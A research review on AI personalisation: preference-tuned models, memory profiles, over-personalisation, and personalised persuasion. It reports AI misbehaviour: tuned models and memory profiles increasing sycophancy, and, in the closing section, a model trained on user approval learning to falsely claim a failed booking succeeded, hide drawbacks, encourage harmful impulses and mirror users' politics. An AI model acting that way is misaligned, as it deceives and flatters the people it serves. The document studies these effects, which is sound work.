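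Even the 1.46-point gap may be an overestimate. Computing errors sometimes stopped a model from answering, and they affected the pooled model most often. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for the errors statistically, but the gap fell to 0.9 points when they left out the affected conversations, 0.7 when they left out the affected rounds and 0.4 when they left out the affected participants.

The pooled model also felt personal to users. Participants rated it 5.5 points higher than the unmodified model on how likely it was to know their preferences, and rated the personal model 7.0 points higher. In 79% of rounds, the first answer they picked as their favourite was also the one they picked as most personalised. They seem to treat answers they like as personalised, so a user's feeling that an assistant knows them is poor evidence that it does.

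The prompted model's result is weak evidence about stored profiles in today's leading chatbots, because the models were small and open and the researchers hadn't optimised the prompts. The prompted model also wrote the shortest answers. With length held constant, it did no worse than the unmodified model in picks and rankings, although its ratings were about 2 points lower.

### Why the vector added so little

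*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the original PRISM ratings to estimate how much each feature of an answer mattered to each person. People differed in stable ways, most of all about length. On the paper's scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, and the rest differ in how strongly they prefer longer ones. A pooled model that favours longer answers would then match the direction of preference for about nine people in ten, leaving little for a personal vector to correct.

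Individual tastes are also hard to measure from so few conversations. Participants had a median of six each, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with estimates from the other half (0.02 on average). The tastes may still be real, because the correlations were nearly as low when Chen and colleagues simulated people whose tastes differed by the estimated amount.

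They then predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher in a new conversation. A simple pooled model was right 65.8% of the time. The most useful kinds of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. Demographic details made the predictions less accurate.

A third possibility is that the message already reveals much of what the person wants. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a pooled model can learn which kind of answer suits which kind of message. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that length mattered more to people when they had written a longer message or raised a controversial topic. A generic partner can respond to both the length of a message and its topic. If the participants returned to their old topics in 2025,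 the pooled model had already learned from ratings of very similar conversations.

The ratings were also two years old. When shown their 2023 statements about how an AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that the statements still held. But people's stated values only weakly predict which concrete features they reward, so this is modest evidence that their tastes in answers stayed the same. Their experience did change, with daily use of language models rising from 5% of participants in 2023 to 32% in 2025.

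The experiment can't separate these explanations. The personal and pooled models differed in how they were trained as well as in their vectors. Giving some participants the personal model with the generic vector, or with another person's vector, would have isolated the vector's effect. Huang and colleagues made a similar swap with their pages of advice.

### Length, flattery and friendliness

Tuning on ratings changed the models' answers in several ways, including their length. The tuned models' first answers were on average 71 characters longer than those of the other two models, despite the 50-word instruction. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. With length held constant, the personal and pooled models each had 1.19 times the unmodified model's odds of being ranked best.

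(This adjustment may go too far. If people really do find a slightly longer answer more useful, writing one is part of serving them well.)

GPT-5.4 graded the conversations for other traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher on *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the model should correct or question them. They scored 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences or acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers.

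With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the models suggests that greater specificity accounted for about 2 rating points and greater sycophancy for about 1. These are associations, so the real effects could be larger or smaller, but a noticeable part of the gain from tuning probably came from telling people what they wanted to hear. The pooled model became more sycophantic without a stored user profile, though such profiles can also make a chatbot too agreeable.

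### Asking and inferring

After the chats, participants rated six ways for an AI to learn about them by how useful, comfortable and respectful of their control they would be. These are the averages out of 100:

| What the AI learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Preferences the user has written down | 76 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 |
| The full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
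| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

People clearly preferred the first two, which require the user to tell the AI something on purpose. They thought an AI that used their chat history would be nearly as useful but would give them less control.

In the PRISM survey, people rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Their relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their requests for shorter or longer answers in earlier conversations did. An assistant would therefore probably learn more by asking "Was that too long?" than by asking how much someone values helpfulness.

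Asking can also supply what a profile leaves out. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) tested a workplace assistant that already had information about its users' expertise. This moderately improved their performance in a timed exam, but the detailed examples and explanations that non-experts like in calmer settings helped them less under time pressure. Even with the right information about their expertise, the assistant still needed to find out whether they were in a hurry.

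### Participants played by GPT-4o

Researchers often test personalised models on simulated users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. They gave it the participant's demographic details, statement about AI behaviour and description of their values. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

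| Source of the ranking | Matched the person's favourite | Agreement with the person's full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own 0–100 ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Chance | 25% | 0 |

(Full agreement would be 1. The first row shows that people aren't entirely consistent either.)

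Averaged over all users, the simulated rankings had correlations of 0.98 or more with the human results. But the version given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one. A simulation can therefore show that tuning helps and still get the comparison between personal and pooled tuning wrong.

The users simulated by GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first. After their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while real users stayed fairly close to 25% for each position. The simulated users were also much more flattering than real ones and often repeated details from their profiles. When free to choose a controversial topic, they tended to pick safe policy debates such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion and immigration.

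GPT-4o is now an old model, and this was a simple way to use it, so newer simulators may do better. But simulated users also supplied most of the evidence for ToM-SWE, and *PersonaChatBench* (2026) still relies on them, ranking 20 assistants by how well they serve simulated people. In its customer service tasks, the assistants' average score varied by 9 points with the type of user, even though the underlying problems stayed the same. Real users of those types might produce a quite different spread.

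### The case for personal specialists

*Position: Assistive AI requires Personalized Specialists, not Generalists* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the most valuable assistants will be closely tied to one person and their surroundings over a long time. Its examples are agents that handle someone's routine web tasks, wearable devices that predict what the wearer will do next, and household robots. It argues that the most important data in these settings appears only after the assistant starts work, as a continuous record of what the assistant did and how the person responded.

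PRISM-X tests a small part of this question. It shows that a few old ratings per person add little to a good pooled model in general conversations lasting minutes. Its personal vectors never changed after training, so the experiment didn't test learning during use. The model had 8 billion parameters and could only talk, and the conversations required little knowledge of each user's circumstances. A pooled model can learn from anyone's ratings that most people like a specific, fairly full answer, but it can't learn from other people's ratings which shelf someone's pans go on or which of their two email accounts is for work.

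*Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) reports much larger gains with more personal data and a larger personal component, which stores 1.25 million numbers per user instead of ten. The researchers trained a model on each user's earlier records and tested it on later ones. It was nearly twice as accurate as a general model at tagging films the way the user would. Some of the gain probably came from learning the task, since models trained on one group of users also improved results for people outside the group. The tests also measured how well a model reproduced what a user had written or chosen, not how well it helped them.

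The marketing-plan experiment did measure help with real work, but it had no assistant tuned on many people's feedback for comparison.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for personal models on the grounds that pooling serves minorities badly. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model trained on the average will favour directness and serve the 40% badly. This is a real drawback of pooling, and average results like those in PRISM-X could hide a small group that gains a lot from a personal model. But a personal model must also identify which users belong to the 40%, and six conversations may not be enough for that.

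The essay *guardian angel* goes further and proposes "digital twins", models that emulate one user's personality, values and preferences and direct other agents on the user's behalf. In an early test of this idea, GPT-4o simulated the participants poorly, but it had only a short profile of each person, and a twin could learn from years of a person's writing.

Learning continuously from one person also risks reinforcing flattery. In PRISM-X, one round of tuning on ratings produced more flattering models, and people rated flattery highly again. A specialist that kept learning from its user's approval could repeat that cycle every week. The ICML paper lists self-reinforcing errors among the problems researchers still have to solve.

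## Memory profiles and undue agreement

Tuning on people's ratings made the PRISM-X models more flattering. A memory feature can also make a chatbot more agreeable without further training by adding notes about the user before their questions.

Only unwarranted agreement or flattery counts as sycophancy, so counting how often a model agrees doesn't measure it. Users are often right.

### When agreement is warranted

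*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months, and whose daughter then developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings. A good reply can acknowledge that the anger is reasonable, but it should also point out that these reviews would be fake and that one honest, documented review would be more credible. A reply that goes along with the whole plan is sycophantic, even though the grievance is fair.

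The researchers therefore label each claim before they judge the reply. The assistant should correct "The Great Wall is visible from space," which is false, and express doubt about "Turmeric cures arthritis," which lacks good evidence. It usually doesn't need to do either when a user says "My boss yelled at me today."

A user's opinion can also be evidence. Suppose an assistant gives a medical claim a 5% chance of being true, and a stored note shows that the user believes it. If people like this user believe such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false, the probability rises to

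*0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.10*

The assistant should still disagree. If the user is a specialist who would believe a true claim 90% of the time and a false one only 5% of the time, the probability rises to about 0.49, and the assistant should check again. So knowing the user can justify some extra agreement, but only if the knowledge bears on whether the claim is true. (A note that turns up in ten conversations is still one piece of evidence.)

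### How a memory reaches the model

Memory systems differ in their details, but Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual steps:

1. The system extracts short statements about the user from past conversations, such as "prefers concise writing".
2. It stores them, sometimes after combining them into a profile.
3. When the user asks something new, it looks for memories related to the question.
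4. It adds those memories to the text that the model reads before answering.

A related memory isn't always a good guide to the answer. A user's taste for concise writing supports keeping a reply short, but it's a poor reason to leave required details out of a team report. Xiang and colleagues also put misleading memories in front of factual questions, such as a user's memory of learning at school that the Great Wall can be seen from space. The share of sycophantic answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

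Extraction can make things worse by dropping the context of a statement. Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses. The system may save only "User believes antibiotics cure colds". Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or the memories that a commercial system had extracted. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one that the misconception suggested:

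| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied only one or two memories, averaging 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. These memories did far more damage than the whole conversation they came from.

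Mem0 seems to record what users say and little of what the assistant says. Its rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. When the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Across the three systems, accurate memories corrected 72% to 87% of the answers that the model had at first got wrong on moral questions. The models evidently followed both accurate and inaccurate memories.

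### Two weeks of real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at US colleges spent two weeks asking a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. They sent an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case the forum had decided that they had. Every scenario ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. (GPT-4o made these judgements and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.)

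Each model answered without context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that conversation. The last two columns give the change in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With the conversation | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
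| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a profile, Gemini told people they had done nothing wrong in roughly three quarters of cases where the forum had blamed them. (The Llama figures are less reliable, because long contexts often reduced it to gibberish and the researchers had to drop those cases.)

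The profile came from the conversation, so it couldn't contain more information about the student. Yet in three of the models it raised agreement much more than the conversation did. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. A short profile is also harder to overlook than a remark in 34,000 tokens of chat. Testing the profile without the instruction would help separate these explanations.

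Other results suggest that knowledge of the user played a small part. The researchers had Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions. Agreement was not significantly higher when the descriptions were more accurate. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with the student's own conversation might therefore have come from having any conversation at all.

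The result was different for political explanations. Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, the conversation made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards the student's views by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with cases where it made no guess.

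So an assistant has to know a user's politics to mirror them, but it can tell a user they did nothing wrong while knowing little about them. Mirroring is also harder to call a mistake here, because the task was to name one policy the government *could* adopt, and a policy the student likes is a correct answer. Mirroring becomes a problem if the student never hears of any others.

The students used a single model. Companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the interfaces that researchers use, so Jain and colleagues built the profiles with a simple prompting method from earlier research. Commercial systems may do better or worse.

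### A matching profile and a stranger's

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, separated these influences more carefully. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages written for 953 invented users, or *personas*. Each message makes a claim that an assistant shouldn't simply accept. In one, a student has based a college application essay on a statistic that gender-inclusive housing lowers rates of mental health crises. The student thinks it came from a reputable site, and the essay is due in three days. The statistic is unsupported, so the assistant should object despite the deadline.

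Fourteen models answered the same messages with different material added to their context. Without any added material, they agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the persona | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different persona | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Long conversation with the persona | +1.7 |
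| Long conversation with a very different persona | +2.2 |
| Long series of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| The persona's profile, then the maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| The persona's profile, then the persona's conversation | +3.53 |

A stranger's conversation raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than the persona's own, so this effect can't come from knowing the user. An equally long series of technical questions lowered agreement, which rules out length as the cause. Even a mixture with about 10% personal conversation had an effect of 2.4 points. Perhaps a friendly exchange about someone's life makes a friendly reply more likely, whoever the person is.

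A matching profile had the largest effect of all, while a stranger's had almost none. But the test may exaggerate how much the match matters. The researchers had a model write each message around a trait of the persona that would make disagreement awkward, such as expertise in one field that the user treats as expertise in another. The matching profile confirms that trait. The stranger's profile belonged to someone chosen to differ as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race, so it may have looked like a mistake. The profile of a fairly similar person might have had an effect somewhere in between.

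A profile also mattered less when it was further from the question. Its added effect fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when the technical questions came in between, and to 1.82 when the persona's own conversation did. That conversation may already have contained much of the information in the profile.

All 14 models became more agreeable when given a matching profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Claude 4.6 Opus almost never agreed inappropriately even without one, so a memory profile doesn't necessarily make a model sycophantic. The models ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones have since replaced most of them, so the average is a poor guide to the best current chatbots. The invented personas also state their preferences more clearly than real people do, which probably inflates the effect.

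The message's wording made a bigger difference than the profile. Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear criticism, compared with 14.0% from users who invited it. A generic partner with no memory can also agree inappropriately.

### Almost any profile will do

Wang and colleagues, in their study of the hidden costs of personalisation, asked more directly whether sycophancy depends on who the user is. They took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different sets of user information:

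| How many of the personas drew a sycophantic answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least three quarters | 57.8% |
| Between these levels | 36.7% |
| At most a quarter | 5.5% |

Only 5.5% of the cases were specific to a few profiles, but the models do use what a profile contains. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, and 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. Most profiles lead the model to take the user's side, and the content determines which side that is.

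This may also explain why a stranger's profile had so little effect in SycoDrift. The claim there was in the user's message, and the stranger's profile was usually unrelated to it. In the preference experiment, the profile itself contained the opinion for the model to follow.

The 57.8% may include some questions that invite agreement even without a profile. On a scale where 100 means full resistance to sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 52.1 with no user information. But profiles clearly increased sycophancy. GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.2 to 10.3 with a profile, but only to 72.9 with memories retrieved from past conversations. Profiles increased sycophancy more than retrieved memories did in 12 of the 13 models.

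Most memory profiles can cause sycophancy, so a safeguard that works the same way for everyone has a good chance of helping, without the designer having to identify particular kinds of user.

### Memories that don't belong in the answer

An assistant can also overuse what it knows about a user without agreeing with them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a retired police officer asks how GDP differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 answers correctly, then compares GDP to the crime statistics that measure a city's safety. In another, a student asks what a balance sheet shows. The model explains it and then brings up her new baby, her lack of sleep and her college's counselling service.

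The comparison with crime statistics is a bit silly but harmless. Someone who asked about balance sheets may find the remarks about her baby intrusive.

Profiles can also reduce the number of options a model mentions. Wang and colleagues collected the suggestions that models made to 50 personas and marked which would be useful to each one. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options without user information and 34.2% with a profile. A shorter list can help if it contains the best options, but some of the omissions matched stereotypes about the user's gender, age or health. The user can't easily notice these omissions because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

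*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of over-personalisation with 1,700 questions based on the long chat histories of 20 people. Some questions have nothing to do with the user, as when a cooking enthusiast asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others only seem related to the user's interests, contain a false belief, or refer to a memory that doesn't exist. About half test whether the assistant keeps giving similar answers to different questions.

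Adding memory lowered scores by between 26.2% and 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system. The researchers also tested how well each system recalled facts about the user. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, where higher is better in both columns:

| Memory system | Recall of facts about the user | Avoidance of over-personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.1 |
| Simple search of past conversations | 48.7 | 56.0 |
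| Mem0 | 6.1 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 77.9 | 41.9 |

The two systems with the best recall over-personalised the most. But Mem0 did poorly on both recall and over-personalisation, and MemOS recalled far more than MemU while over-personalising slightly less. So over-personalisation doesn't have to rise in proportion to recall.

Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, and is only a rough guide to what determined the answer. Better search would solve only part of the problem, because a memory can be closely related to a question without helping to answer it.

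### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to have the model check, before it answers, whether it needs the user's information. Wang and colleagues tried this with models that had both a profile and retrieved memories. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for avoiding irrelevant personal details rose from 21.5 to 81.0 out of 100. Resistance to sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 when the model had no user information. The share of useful options it mentioned rose from 22.1% to 36.3%, about half of the 71.3% it mentioned without user information. A model that checks can easily leave out an unneeded remark about someone's job, but it is harder for it to detect that its opinion has already shifted towards the user's.

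Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model uses them. The stronger methods, which included a reminder to check relevance, improved over-personalisation scores by up to 20.0% but lowered recall of facts about the user by up to 8.5%. The gentler methods kept recall stable but improved the scores by at most 6.7%. None of the five brought the scores close to those the model gets without memory.

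Turning memory off avoids these problems but also removes its benefits. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and Zhou, 2026) compared this with a gate that keeps, rewrites or drops each memory, using MemSyco-Bench, which includes both tasks where the assistant should use a memory and tasks where it shouldn't. The gate preserved substantially more of the average accuracy than dropping every memory did, even when the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more sycophantic. Altering it to make them less sycophantic had no clear added benefit.

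A designer can also fix the notes before they reach the model. Bensal and colleagues tested one version of a memory system that took in the assistant's side of the conversation, and another that summarised the history instead of saving isolated statements. Both changes substantially reduced sycophancy, and the modified systems recalled facts at least as well as ordinary ones. This is the most promising result of the group because it seems to lose no useful personalisation. For example, "User believed antibiotics cure colds; the assistant explained that they don't" is a better note than "User believed antibiotics cure colds". Such notes won't help with a mistake that nobody has corrected yet.

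Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their profile, marking which details influenced each answer, and letting them turn personalisation down, but haven't tested these ideas. Such controls would probably help more with a stray remark about someone's baby than with flattery, since participants in PRISM-X tended to rate flattering answers higher.

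## Persuasion and manipulation with knowledge of the person

A memory profile can shift a chatbot's answers towards what its user already thinks. It might also help a company use the chatbot to persuade the user to buy a subscription, or a campaign use it to win their vote. Experiments so far give only weak support to the idea that knowing someone's age, politics and worries helps an assistant find arguments that persuade them.

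### Explaining, persuading and manipulating

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant about two savings plans, and the assistant's partner model includes her worry about debt. With that same model, the assistant could respond in three ways. It can explain how each plan would affect her loan repayments and leave the choice to her. It can argue openly for the cheaper plan and give its reasons. Or it can use her worry to get her to sign up for the expensive plan before she has read about the fees.

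Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate the second case from the third. *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it works only if they survive the person's scrutiny. *Manipulation* gets around the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation wrongs Nadia even if it fails, which Akbulut and colleagues call *process harm*. If it succeeds and leaves her worse off, there is *outcome harm* too. (Explaining differs from both because the assistant isn't aiming at a particular conclusion, although its choice of what to explain can still favour one.)

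Most experiments on personalised persuasion measure only how much people's opinions change. Good and bad arguments can both change opinions, so these experiments can show whether knowing the person makes an assistant more persuasive, but not whether it makes the assistant more manipulative.

### The 81.2% and its baseline

The most cited result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

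| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent afterwards |
|---|---|
| Person without the data | baseline |
| Person with the data | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without the data | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with the data | +81.2% |

The 81.2% therefore compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. It combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. The last two rows isolate the effect of the data. Their ratio, 1.812 / 1.219, is about 1.49, a rise of roughly 49%.

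The original paper reported that this smaller difference was significant (P = 0.04). In September, *Author Correction* (2026) attributed this to a calculation error. The correct figure is +48.7%, with P = 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 people in each GPT-4 group, the experiment was too small to show whether personal data helped GPT-4 a great deal or hardly at all.

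The 81.2% figure is an increase in odds, which also makes it sound larger than it is. Raising even odds by 81.2% takes a probability from 50% to 64.4%, not to 91%. This conversion produces the paper's other well-known figure, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The same conversion gives about 60% for GPT-4 with the data against GPT-4 without it.

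Later papers often omit or misstate the baseline for the 81.2% figure. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites the figure without a baseline. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) describe the comparison correctly in the introduction to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, but when they choose their sample size, they treat the figure as an increase in the probability of persuasion due to personalisation.

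Two other details make the result harder to interpret. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move away from their opponent's position, perhaps because they had just spent ten minutes arguing against it. Part of GPT-4's advantage may be that it avoided this reaction. GPT-4 also wrote in much the same style with the data as without it, according to the study's measures of features such as analytical language and emotional tone. If the data did help, it probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose.

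### Personal data against plain information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

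The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons for it into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further facts about each person, or used a second model to pick the reply predicted to be most persuasive to that person. On average across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect that was 8.5 points without it. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

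| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personalising | +0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.94 to +3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |

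Models persuaded people most when they packed their replies with information. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could test went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalising was worth about as much as one or two extra claims. (This is a comparison between prompting strategies, and adding a claim to a particular conversation might not have the same effect.)

When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more convincing. But hardly anyone can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so a persuader that knows nothing about its listener can still mislead them on a large scale. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes knowingly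 misrepresenting the facts.

### Messages for the wrong person

A persuader can also misjudge the person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short appeals from cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by humans. Each participant could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it among the charities. Some appeals were generic, some targeted the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some targeted the opposite kind of person, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal aimed at a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

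In the first experiment, with 658 people, the matched appeals raised no more money than the generic ones, and the mismatched appeals raised slightly less. The second experiment had 642 participants and new human writers:

| Second experiment | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each charity | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's appeals (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

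Whether the charity should act on a guess about the reader depends on which outcome it cares about. If it cares only about donations, it should personalise even when its guesses are usually wrong, because mismatched appeals barely reduced donations. If it cares how people rate its messages, perhaps because it wants them to read the next one, personalising with GPT-4.5 could only do harm, because appeals based on a right guess were rated no higher than the generic appeal and those based on a wrong guess were rated about 0.4 points lower.

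A real profile would rarely be wrong about everything, so these mismatches are a worst case. The sums were also tiny, and people may think harder about donating 50 dollars.

### A chatbot that receives heart rates

In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot data on people's reactions, which, unlike age and politics, change from minute to minute. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while the chatbot argued against opinions they had chosen. Each person had four conversations, and the chatbot received the measurements in two of them. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

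Before people knew the chatbot had the measurements, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive with them than without them on a seven-point scale. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The effects are large, but the study is small and people discussed different topics in each condition.

The measurements may not be what made the chatbot more persuasive, however. The chatbot was also told to infer the person's state and choose its tone accordingly, but only when sensing was on. It asked fewer questions in that condition, with question marks in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% when sensing was off. A more assertive chatbot might have been more persuasive even without sensors. Wei and colleagues could test this by keeping the instructions and giving the chatbot another person's heartbeat data.

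After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that their opinions moved any less. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell what it was doing with them. Telling people that a device senses them may therefore offer little protection if they can't see how the sensing affects the replies.

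### Why the results differ

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. The interval in the corrected debate study is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their study had tens of thousands of participants, so its estimate is much more precise.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personal data may help more in a conversation than in a single message. This would fit Dalmiere and colleagues' result, in which 835 participants read texts on ten issues and GPT-4's personalised texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. But Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations, and the gain from personalisation was still small.

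Stored data may be less necessary in a conversation, because a person who disagrees usually says why, and the model can then answer that objection without knowing their age or party. A generic partner can do this kind of within-session adaptation. Stored facts help only if they reveal something the person hasn't said and if different people need different arguments.

None of these experiments tested a deep user model. The persuaders had only six demographic facts, a paragraph of reasons or a few minutes of heart-rate data. An assistant with years of someone's conversations might know whom they trust, what they regret and when they tend to give in. Akbulut and colleagues point out that an earlier set of studies, which matched messages to people's psychological profiles, did find a significant advantage. The evidence is good that basic personal data adds little to political persuasion, but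 it doesn't show how much years of memory would add.

### When the chatbot changes its position

Users can also influence the assistant. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement, some debated a standard chatbot, and some debated one that had been given information about their background and views. The researchers tracked both the person's position and the chatbot's.

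People hardly changed their minds, but the chatbot moved substantially towards their views. Personal information made both sides move more. Either side was most likely to shift when people told personal stories.

A persuader that gives in this easily is unlikely to change anyone's opinions. But someone who wants to test a view against an independent critic may instead hear it repeated back, and may take this as a sign that their argument won. The personalised chatbot's change of position resembles the sycophancy that memory profiles produce, though a chatbot can also change position because it has heard a good argument.

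### Training on users' approval

In the studies above, somebody told the model to persuade. A model can also learn to influence people without being told to if its training rewards it for their approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that was current at the time. Simulated users talked with it and gave a thumbs up or down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated. There were four settings:

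- In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful impulses when users wanted it to.
- When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

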